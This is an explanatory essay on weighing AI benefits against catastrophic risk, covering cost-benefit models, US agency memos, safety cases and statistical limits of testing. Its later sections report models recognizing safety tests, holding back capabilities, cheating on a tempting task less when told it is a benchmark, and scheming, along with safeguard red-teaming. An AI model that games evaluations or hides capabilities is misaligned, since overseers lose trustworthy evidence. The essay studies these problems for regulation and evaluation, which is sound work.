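A yearly comparison of benefits and risks assumes that the regulator can reverse its decision the next year, which it can't do if the developer has published the model for anyone to download. If the chance of a disaster is 1 in 100 each year, the chance of at least one within ten years is almost 10%.

An auditor can estimate the value of keeping a decision reversible. If more research revealed which of the five probabilities is correct, the regulator would release the assistant in three of the five cases and withhold it in the other two, for an average gain of $2.8 billion a year. Without the research, the best choice is to withhold it and gain nothing. Even a test that could detect only the 1 in 100 case would be worth about $1.8 billion a year. A developer that publishes the model before doing the research cannot use the results to decide whether to release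 it.

Waiting can do irreversible harm too. Weitzman points out that greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, but that a country also can't recover the money if it spends heavily on clean technology it turns out not to need. If AI is delayed, people may die before a treatment arrives.

### Deaths that the technology prevents

If the assistant also saved about 1,700 lives a year, for example by spotting dangerous drug combinations, it would break even on the mean estimate. That is only one user in 58,000, so a developer has a strong incentive to claim that it saves them. The auditor should ask for the kind of evidence a drug maker would need.

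In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) shows how much this kind of benefit can matter by considering AI that makes people much richer but might kill everyone. In the simplest model in the 2023 working paper, each year of using the AI raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance of extinction. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. That ratio rises as people get richer, and society should stop using the AI when it reaches ten, because the expected loss from a 1% chance of extinction then equals the 10% gain in consumption.

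How long society should use the AI depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so society should use the AI for 40 years. People end up 55 times richer if they survive, but there is a one in three chance that they don't. At a coefficient of 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, so society should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't start using the AI at either coefficient. Jones calls both yearly risk figures "completely made up".

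A second model doesn't need a figure for the actual risk. It calculates the largest one-time chance of extinction worth accepting if AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year:

| Risk aversion | Faster growth | Infinite consumption at once | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a coefficient of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because wealth can raise well-being only up to a limit, and people in a rich country are already fairly close to it. This limit doesn't apply to added years of life. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, which is worth a great deal even to people who are already rich.

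These percentages depend on assumptions that an auditor shouldn't adopt without checking. The model leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. As Jones acknowledges, many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. The poor would also gain more from extra consumption than the rich, so they might accept a risk that the rich would refuse.

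In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes the argument about longer lives much further. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep their death rate as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. On those figures, launching it immediately would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would be 33%.

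Those limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay depends on how quickly researchers can make the system safer. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and more than nine years when it starts at 50%. If the risk stays at 50%, the best choice depends on how much people value the distant future. They should launch at once if they care equally about all years of life, but never launch if they discount the future by 3% a year.

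Bostrom also models safety tests. The best plan is then for developers to launch quickly if the system keeps passing its tests and wait longer if it keeps failing. He notes that this only works if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

The calculation counts only people who are already alive. According to an opening note in the online version, any overall judgment about timing would also have to include other important factors. The most obvious is future generations, and Bostrom had shown in 2003 that counting them could justify very long delays. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly favoring a rush to superintelligence, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. In Bostrom's model, people would also disagree about timing for selfish reasons, because those who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch.

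An auditor reviewing one release should scrutinize speculative benefits as closely as speculative risks, and credit the release only with the deaths that it prevents itself. Otherwise almost any product could pass. About 170,000 people die every day, so a developer might argue that its assistant has a 1 in 50 chance of bringing Bostrom's cures forward by a single day, which would be worth up to 3,400 expected lives, or $34 billion. That is more than the whole expected loss from the disaster.

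### How much safety spending the numbers justify

Developers can usually pay to make a system safer before releasing it. A safeguard that cut every risk estimate for the assistant by 90% would reduce the expected loss from $22 billion to $2.2 billion a year. That reduction would be worth about $20 billion a year to society, four times the assistant's total benefit, but withholding the assistant would be much cheaper than paying that much for the safeguard. Release would be worthwhile only if the safeguard cost less than $2.8 billion a year, which is the assistant's benefit minus the remaining expected loss.

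Jones similarly asks how much to spend to reduce the risk of extinction. Someone who values their life at $10 million should pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, and $100,000 is more than the United States' annual GDP per person. Jones also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of roughly 0.3%.

The main calculation assumes a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years. It also assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and that no amount of spending could remove more than half. On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, or about $4.5 trillion a year for the United States. The calculation counts only people alive now. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies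 much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without appeal to the distant future.

However, the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is only a fifth as effective, the best amount to spend is zero. Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in about a third of the runs. Nobody knows whether the world could usefully spend trillions of dollars on AI safety, and the answer depends on that at least as much as on the value of a life.

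### How US agencies weigh the benefits and risks of their own AI

The American government has required its own agencies to make comparisons of this kind, though without the arithmetic. In March 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which set minimum practices for AI that affects people's safety or rights.

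Before using such a system, an agency had to test it under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, expected benefit, risks and the quality of its data. According to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*, agencies were not to use AI if its expected benefits did not outweigh its risks even after they had tried to reduce those risks. According to the National Law Review, agencies also had to review that comparison independently and get enough information from vendors to do the assessment.

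The memo therefore put the burden of proof on the agency that wanted to use the AI, and part of the burden of production on the company that sold it. According to a summary on JD Supra, an agency that couldn't apply the safeguards by December 1, 2024 had to stop using the system, unless it could show that stopping would increase the risks to safety or rights or create an unacceptable impediment.

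In April 2025 OMB replaced this memo with M-25-21, which uses a single category, "high-impact AI". This means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or significant effect on rights or safety, as Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* explains. Agencies must still test such systems before deployment and document their purpose and expected benefits, according to Epstein Becker Green's *New Federal Agency Policies and Protocols for Artificial Intelligence Utilization and Procurement*. They had 365 days to document that they were following the minimum practices. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* reports that agencies must pause or stop using systems that don't comply, and publish their risk determinations and any waivers with reasons.

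The second memo came from a new administration that wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, but Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasizes how much stayed the same. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both memos to the same decade of work by campaigners, companies and academics.

Neither memo requires agencies to put benefits and risks on one scale or estimate the probability of a disaster. This approach is workable for software that helps decide who gets a disability payment, because officials can count the wrong decisions and correct many of them. It would help much less with the assistant, where the result depends on an event that has never happened.

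### Are the numbers just guesses?

Critics of cost-benefit analysis object that precise figures make guesses look like measurements. The $22 billion loss is an average of five guesses, one of which accounts for most of the total. A developer that wanted approval could report the median instead and appear just as rigorous. Officials may also give too much weight to effects stated in dollars.

The objection is a good reason to distrust a single figure, but a regulator who refuses to estimate the probability of disaster still makes an implicit guess, which nobody else can check. A regulator who approves the assistant because it provides $5 billion in benefits acts as if the probability were below 1 in 2,000, and one who blocks it because of the danger acts as if it were higher. Weitzman similarly criticizes analysts who drop a probability because it is small and imprecise, since this amounts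 to setting it to zero.

Experts can at least publish their guesses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the probabilities that 272 experts gave to different levels of harm from AI between 2025 and 2030. The experts answered once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming practical precautions, so readers can see how much difference the experts expect the precautions to make.

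The break-even probability also doesn't depend on how likely anyone thinks the disaster is. A regulator who doesn't know whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million can still require the developer to show that its mean estimate, including the worst cases, is below 1 in 2,000.

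## Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The company that wants to use the system writes the case, and a regulator or another reviewer decides whether to accept it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a system is unsafe unless its developer argues convincingly that it isn't. The developer therefore carries both the burden of producing evidence and the burden of proof. But it normally has to prove only that the system is safe enough, not that anyone benefits from it.

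### From an oil platform to AI

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the British nuclear industry's formal adoption of safety cases to 1965. The offshore oil industry adopted them only after the disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, in July 1988. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. Gas escaped and exploded, neighboring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into the connected pipelines, and 167 people died.

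A government inspector had visited Piper Alpha shortly before the explosion. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found the inspections too superficial to test whether the platform was safe. The rules at the time mostly specified equipment, so an operator could comply without working out how a fire might spread. Cullen recommended that each operator identify the major dangers on its own installation and show that it had them under control. Under regulations passed in 1992, an operator cannot run an installation until the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has accepted its safety case.

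No accident on a British offshore installation has since killed as many people. That is weak evidence for safety cases, because such disasters were always rare and the industry changed its equipment and training at the same time. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

They nevertheless think the method suits the most capable AI models. A regulator can't write good detailed rules when experts don't know which precautions are enough, and the few companies that build these models have the money and knowledge to make the argument themselves. But a reviewer has to use a lot of judgment, which outsiders may find hard to check if parts of the case are secret.

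### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components:

- **Scope:** the system, its safeguards, who can use it and for how long the case holds.
- **Objectives:** what "safe enough" means. Their example is a chance below 1 in 10 million a year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
- **Arguments:** the claims that together imply that the system meets the objectives, and the reasoning that connects them.
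- **Evidence:** the test results, expert judgments and records that support the claims.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) adds "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. A developer that writes these down shows the reviewer where to look for flaws.

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to offer a model for six months on its own servers, without letting customers retrain it. The developer's top claim is that during those six months the model can't give people without biological training serious help in making a biological weapon. The sub-claims below follow the pattern that *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives for this kind of argument.

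| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer has found the main ways the model could help | A study by biosecurity experts, and a second list by outsiders who haven't seen the first | The outsiders find a way that the developer missed |
| 2. People who can't do a set of harmless test tasks couldn't make a weapon either | Experts compare the tasks with the skills a weapon would require | The tasks test a step that an attacker could avoid |
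| 3. The model doesn't more than double untrained people's success at the tasks | A randomized trial with and without the model | The trial is too small to rule out a bigger effect |
| 4. The tests brought out the model's full ability | The developer turns off the safeguards, retrains the model on expert examples and tests it again | The model recognizes the test and holds back |
| 5. The first four claims will stay true for six months | The developer keeps the model secure and repeats the tests every month | New software tools make the model more capable |

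The top claim holds only if all five sub-claims are true. It fails, for example, if the model passes every test but the developer missed an important way the model could help. The developer must also defend the reasoning that connects the levels. Goemans and colleagues call replacing a real danger with a test task "substitution", and require a separate claim that the task represents the danger, which is the second sub-claim in the table.

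### How strong is the biological evidence?

The choice of test tasks can greatly affect the result. For example, Clymer and colleagues suggest checking whether a model can correctly answer more than half of a set of questions related to biological weapons. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was beating 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. After that, a developer could hardly base an inability argument on written questions. But answering questions is different from doing laboratory work, so researchers began to test people in laboratories.

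*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps in producing a virus. Of these, 77 could use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters off, and the other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five without it.

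With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.62 times that rate. The third sub-claim in the example allows at most a doubling, so neither a developer who had to prove it nor a regulator who had to disprove it could do so from this trial. There were also signs that the AI helped modestly. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and combining all the tasks gave a best estimate of 1.4 times the internet group's success rate.

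Computer-based studies have found larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on written, coding and other computer tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, lists the novices' accuracy as 4.16 times higher with AI and also lists a 2.53-fold improvement in a separate trial of Claude Opus 4. A developer that cited only the laboratory trial, or a critic who cited only the computer tasks, would omit relevant evidence. The laboratory result is more relevant to what novices can physically do, but it concerns models from mid-2025, and much more capable ones are now on sale.

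Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) relied on much weaker evidence to conclude that Beam gave no material help with biological weapons. Its trial was small, had no laboratory component and found no statistically significant difference. Because Beam is an open-weight model, anyone can download and retrain it, so the fifth sub-claim would need much stronger support than it would for a model that stays on the developer's servers.

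The fourth sub-claim is also getting harder to defend. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that measured help with the whole process of making a weapon hasn't risen steadily from one model to the next. It suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may have shown a dip because it recognized the trial, not because it was less capable.

### When a model is capable of harm

An inability argument is only one of four types that Clymer and colleagues describe. They compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond:

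| Type of argument | Why the diamond is safe | What a developer would argue |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | The model can't cause a catastrophe even without safeguards |
| Control | The robber is in jail | The safeguards prevent a catastrophe |
| Trustworthiness | The robber doesn't steal | The model could cause a catastrophe but reliably won't |
| Deference | The head of security says that the diamond is secure | A trustworthy AI adviser judges the model safe |

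They expect developers to move down this list as models become more capable. This has already begun for biological weapons. Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, so an inability argument like the one in the example no longer works for that model. An inability argument remains possible for novel weapons, but in June 2026 Anthropic called its judgment about them "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models.

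In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind plans for two kinds of safety case against misuse, one based on a model's inability to cause harm and the other on safeguards. The second kind requires a way to turn test results into a level of risk. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere worked one out in detail in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025).

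In this method, a red team (people paid to get around the safeguards) tries to make the model answer a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. The developer then estimates how many real attackers would be willing to spend that much time, and how much the answers would improve their chances of causing harm.

A simplified calculation shows how effective safeguards can need to be. Suppose 100 people a year seriously attempt an attack, each with a 1 in a million chance of success on their own and a 1 in 10,000 chance with the unrestricted model. Without safeguards, the model would add almost 1 in 100 to the yearly chance of a successful attack. If the safeguards stop 99% of the attackers from getting any help, it adds about 1 in 10,000. To reduce the added risk to about 1 in 100,000, the safeguards have to stop 99.9%.

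The developer also has to keep testing after release, because attackers share new tricks. In the 2025 example, the developer forecasts the risk a month ahead and must be able to fix the safeguards, or restrict the model, within that month. The most doubtful assumption is that the red team is at least as good as the attackers, because a team of 30 people may miss something that thousands of users find in a week.

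Trustworthiness arguments are further from being usable. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues thought these arguments would probably require fundamental research advances, because a model might behave well only until it had a good opportunity to misbehave.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British law normally requires an operator to stay below a fixed limit and also to reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Buhl and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as three bands. Above an upper limit the risk is unacceptable, below a lower limit the operator doesn't have to do more, and in between the operator must adopt every reasonable safeguard. For workers, the HSE has put the upper limit at about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year and the lower at about 1 in a million.

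The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner had died when part of an underground roadway gave way, and his widow sued. The board argued that supporting every roadway in its mines would cost too much. The Court of Appeal ruled for the widow. Lord Justice Asquith explained that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it, and escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant by comparison. The board had not made this comparison for the road where Edwards died.

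The operator therefore has the burden of proof, and an evenly balanced case falls far short of meeting it. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applies the same burden in criminal trials, where an accused company must prove that it wasn't reasonably practicable to do more. In the American asbestos case, by contrast, the regulator lost because it hadn't shown that a lighter rule would be inadequate.

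There is no official formula for when costs are grossly disproportionate to benefits. In evidence to an inquiry about the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the HSE suggested that costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it suggested a factor of two when the risk was low and ten when it was high.

Imagine an AI assistant with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people. That is one expected death a year, or a loss of $10 million at $10 million a life. The developer is considering three safeguards, whose effects add up:

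| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Expected deaths avoided | Value of avoiding them | Even balance | Gross disproportion (factor of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better refusal training | $2 million | 0.5 | $5 million | Required | Required |
| A second filter for biology questions | $6 million | 0.2 | $2 million | Not required | Required |
| Staff read every flagged conversation | $15 million | 0.1 | $1 million | Not required | Not required |

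If costs and benefits are weighed equally, the developer adopts only the first safeguard, spending $2 million and leaving 0.5 expected deaths a year. Under the gross disproportion test, it also adds the second filter, which raises total spending to $8 million and lowers expected deaths to 0.3 a year. The second filter costs $30 million per life saved, more than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify.

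One reason to give risk extra weight is that the people at risk usually don't choose the safeguards or share the profits. Another is that the risk may be greatly underestimated. For the assistant in the previous section, the mean estimate of the expected loss was about 22 times the median, so a developer that used the median could buy too little protection even if it gave risk ten times the weight.

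Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP can also help with extinction risks, though like the error-cost rule it needs a finite estimate of the loss. It is more useful for asking developers why they didn't reduce a risk further. As an example of risk reduction, Feakins and colleagues cite a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, used to cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Under ALARP, a British oil operator with a similar result would still have to explain why getting to 0.1% would be grossly expensive.

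A safety case, like a fixed risk threshold, doesn't require the developer to show that its product is valuable. Benefits can still matter indirectly, since a developer loses business if its filter drives away legitimate biologists. Goemans and colleagues say they leave benefits out because they expect someone else to have considered them when deciding how much risk is acceptable. If nobody has, a developer can present an excellent safety case even though no one has asked whether the risk is worth taking.

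### The Nimrod and paper safety

In September 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely leaked onto a hot pipe. The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the Nimrod not long before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

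According to the 2009 review, the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems handed over its work with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, failed to check the work properly.

AI developers may be tempted to make the same assumption, because no earlier model has caused a catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues worry that developers could slip into "paper safety" by writing the safety case only after the model is finished. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of the decisions its engineers made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in testing. They want an AI safety case to begin with choices such as what information about weapons to leave in the training data.

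Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that, now that AI can write safety cases, a coherent one no longer proves that anyone at the company understands the risks. They propose that the person who approves a deployment should have to explain the safety case, predict how the system will behave, challenge the argument and say what they don't understand. They devised tests of these abilities for a fictional robotics company, but haven't yet tried them on real decision-makers.

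The main reply to the Nimrod criticism is that an independent reviewer should challenge the case. QinetiQ's failure shows that the reviewer also needs enough time and access to examine the case, and must be willing to reject it.

### Looking only for evidence of safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and a reviewer of a well-organized argument may not notice what it omits. Leveson recommended that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

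AI researchers have mostly responded by proposing to pair the safety case with an opposing argument. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and that a regulator read it alongside the developer's safety case, as a court hears both sides. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But they also note that the original idea was to replace safety cases with risk cases. The rejection is therefore a weaker objection to using both.

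In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case in which it argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do this, because ordinary oversight stops everyone else. Six outside reviewers then spent about a day a week for three months challenging the safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the results, which were promising.

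Following Leveson's advice, the reviewers looked for ways the argument could fail. They pointed to July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Ordinary controls had let the update through even though nobody had hidden anything. This undermines the claim that oversight reliably prevents severe harm, though the failure was an accident and so doesn't show that a scheming model would succeed. The reviewers also wrote three "counter-cases" against the main parts of the argument. They concluded that the tests gave only weak support for the claim that Gemini lacked the relevant abilities in actual use.

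The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research. If it was research, the company risked nothing by failing to meet the burden of proof it had taken on. The review also took four person-months, which is a long time for a company that releases a new model every few months.

### No agreed pass mark

AI developers have very little precedent for what regulators will accept, while nuclear and offshore operators have decades of it. An example in Buhl and colleagues limits the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to 1 in 10 million a year. Clymer and colleagues illustrate theirs with a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, over the whole deployment. If the deployment lasts a year, the second limit is 10,000 times looser. Both numbers are only illustrations, but a developer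 could choose either and claim to be following the literature.

Goemans and colleagues avoid numbers in their template because they think nobody can yet measure AI risks reliably enough to compare them with a numerical limit. Their objective is that there is no "unacceptable" cyber risk. This wording accurately reflects the state of the science, but a developer and a regulator can interpret it differently. Similarly, Google DeepMind's safety case didn't define "severe harm", so the outside reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion.

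A partial remedy is for the developer to state how confident it is in each claim and which parts of the case are weakest. The reviewers of the Gemini case recommend asking for this, since Google DeepMind hadn't provided it. In the biological example, if a developer is 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. To be 95% sure of the top claim, the developer would need to be about 99% sure of each sub-claim, and to be 99% sure, it would need about 99.8%.

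No trial so far comes close to supporting 99.8% confidence that a capable model can't help with a biological weapon. A regulator can respond by accepting a lower standard, asking for more safeguards or refusing the deployment. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators may want to wait for clearer standards before using safety cases in their decisions. They also think developers should start writing safety cases now, because the standards are unlikely to improve without practice. They would hold back a sufficiently advanced system until someone can make an adequate safety case for it.

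## What testing and staged release can show about rare harms

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests in which nothing went wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on how many tests were run and how closely they resembled real use. Strong evidence about a rare harm requires a very large number of tests.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that a model causes some harm in a single conversation, and suppose testers run *n* independent conversations without seeing it. The chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest value of *p* that the result leaves plausible, statisticians usually ask when that chance would fall to 5%:

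(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

According to what statisticians call the rule of three, after *n* trials without harm, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate of harm is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to surgeons reporting new operations with no complications. After 100 operations without complications, a surgeon can only rule out a complication rate above about 3%.

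To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million trials with no failures. It needs 4.6 million for 99% confidence, or about 4.7 million for 95% confidence if one trial fails. An AI developer can run this many trials by automating the conversations. But at a rate of one in a million, a service that handles a billion conversations a day would still have about 1,000 failures a day. To show that it would have fewer than one a day, the developer would need about three billion trials with no failures.

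*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit as a best estimate can backfire. After 3,000 clean trials, the limit is 1 in 1,000, but an auditor who began by treating every possible rate as equally likely would now expect a rate of about 1 in 3,000. The limit is the right figure for showing that a risk is below a threshold, but using it in a cost-benefit analysis would triple the calculated expected loss. A regulator could then reject the better of two systems just because its developer had tested it less. The best estimate, however, depends on the starting assumption, and another standard way to represent ignorance gives 1 in 6,000.

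### Aircraft software and driverless cars

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how anyone could show that software meets the standards of civil aviation, where a common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

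If an observer starts with no idea of the software's failure rate and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of a million more is about 1 in 1,000. For a 50% chance of a billion more, the observer must already have seen a billion, which would take about 114,000 years.

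Before testing a product, engineers usually know how it was designed and how similar ones have performed, but Littlewood and Strigini found that this evidence helps less than people expect. If a company's method has worked *n* times out of *n*, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it works next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For an AI developer that has released ten models without a catastrophe, the chance that the next release also avoids one is 11/12, or about 92%. Even this estimate is generous, because the formula assumes that the next model resembles the last ten, and developers build new models mainly to do things the old ones couldn't.

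Faster computers have since made very long tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment and the method of checking results can be trusted. AI developers often use one model to grade the conversations of another. If the grader misses half the failures at random, the upper limit doubles to 6/*n*. If it always misses one kind of failure, no number of trials will reveal it.

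In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers in the United States. Those drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the test cars have no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
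| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from applying the rule of three to the death rate for human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove safety by test-driving alone, and recommended pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence arrives.

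In a mailing-list discussion, a software researcher complained that they had chosen numbers to fit their conclusion. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the conclusion is right if miles driven are the only evidence. He agreed that their calculation assumes the car and its surroundings don't change, which is normally wrong. But if a claim fails even under that convenient assumption, it's certainly too optimistic.

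### Why general-purpose AI is harder to test

The rule of three requires independent trials that resemble real use. Three million conversations generated from 3,000 scenarios may provide little more evidence than 3,000 independent trials, which would give an upper limit of only 1 in 1,000 on the rate of harm. Real users will also do things that nobody tested, such as talking to the model for months or connecting it to their company's payroll.

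Attackers make this worse because they deliberately look for failures. Suppose only 1 request in 10 million gets past a model's safeguards. Three million random tests would have a 74% chance of finding none. If one persistent attacker finds a request that works and posts it online, a thousand people can copy it the same afternoon. Crash statistics are a much better guide to next year's crashes than jailbreak tests are to next year's attacks, because road hazards aren't chosen to exploit faults in a car's software.

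### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use. If we pick one transcript of each kind at random, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like 89% of the time. The weakest models would do so 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three American companies' model families, the newest model did best. Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to near the American level in a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

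A model may recognize a test without changing its behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would, and another that found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

When a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, its behavior in the tests can be better or worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. A wrong explanation of the test's purpose moved the model's score in the opposite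 direction from a correct one.

A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 had a more worrying result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used only one task, and the author calls the work very tentative. The result doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding, because the added line told the model what the benchmark was measuring as well as that it was a benchmark.

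The 7% figure would dangerously overstate the case of a developer who bears the burden of proof. If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, and it recognizes nine tests in ten at random, three million clean trials provide only about as much evidence as 300,000 trials it doesn't recognize. If it recognizes every test for the most dangerous kind of harm, the trials provide no evidence about that harm.

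Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its preliminary tests had found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it thought it was being tested, according to a passage from Anthropic quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. In May, Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark said this at the highest rate Apollo had yet seen.

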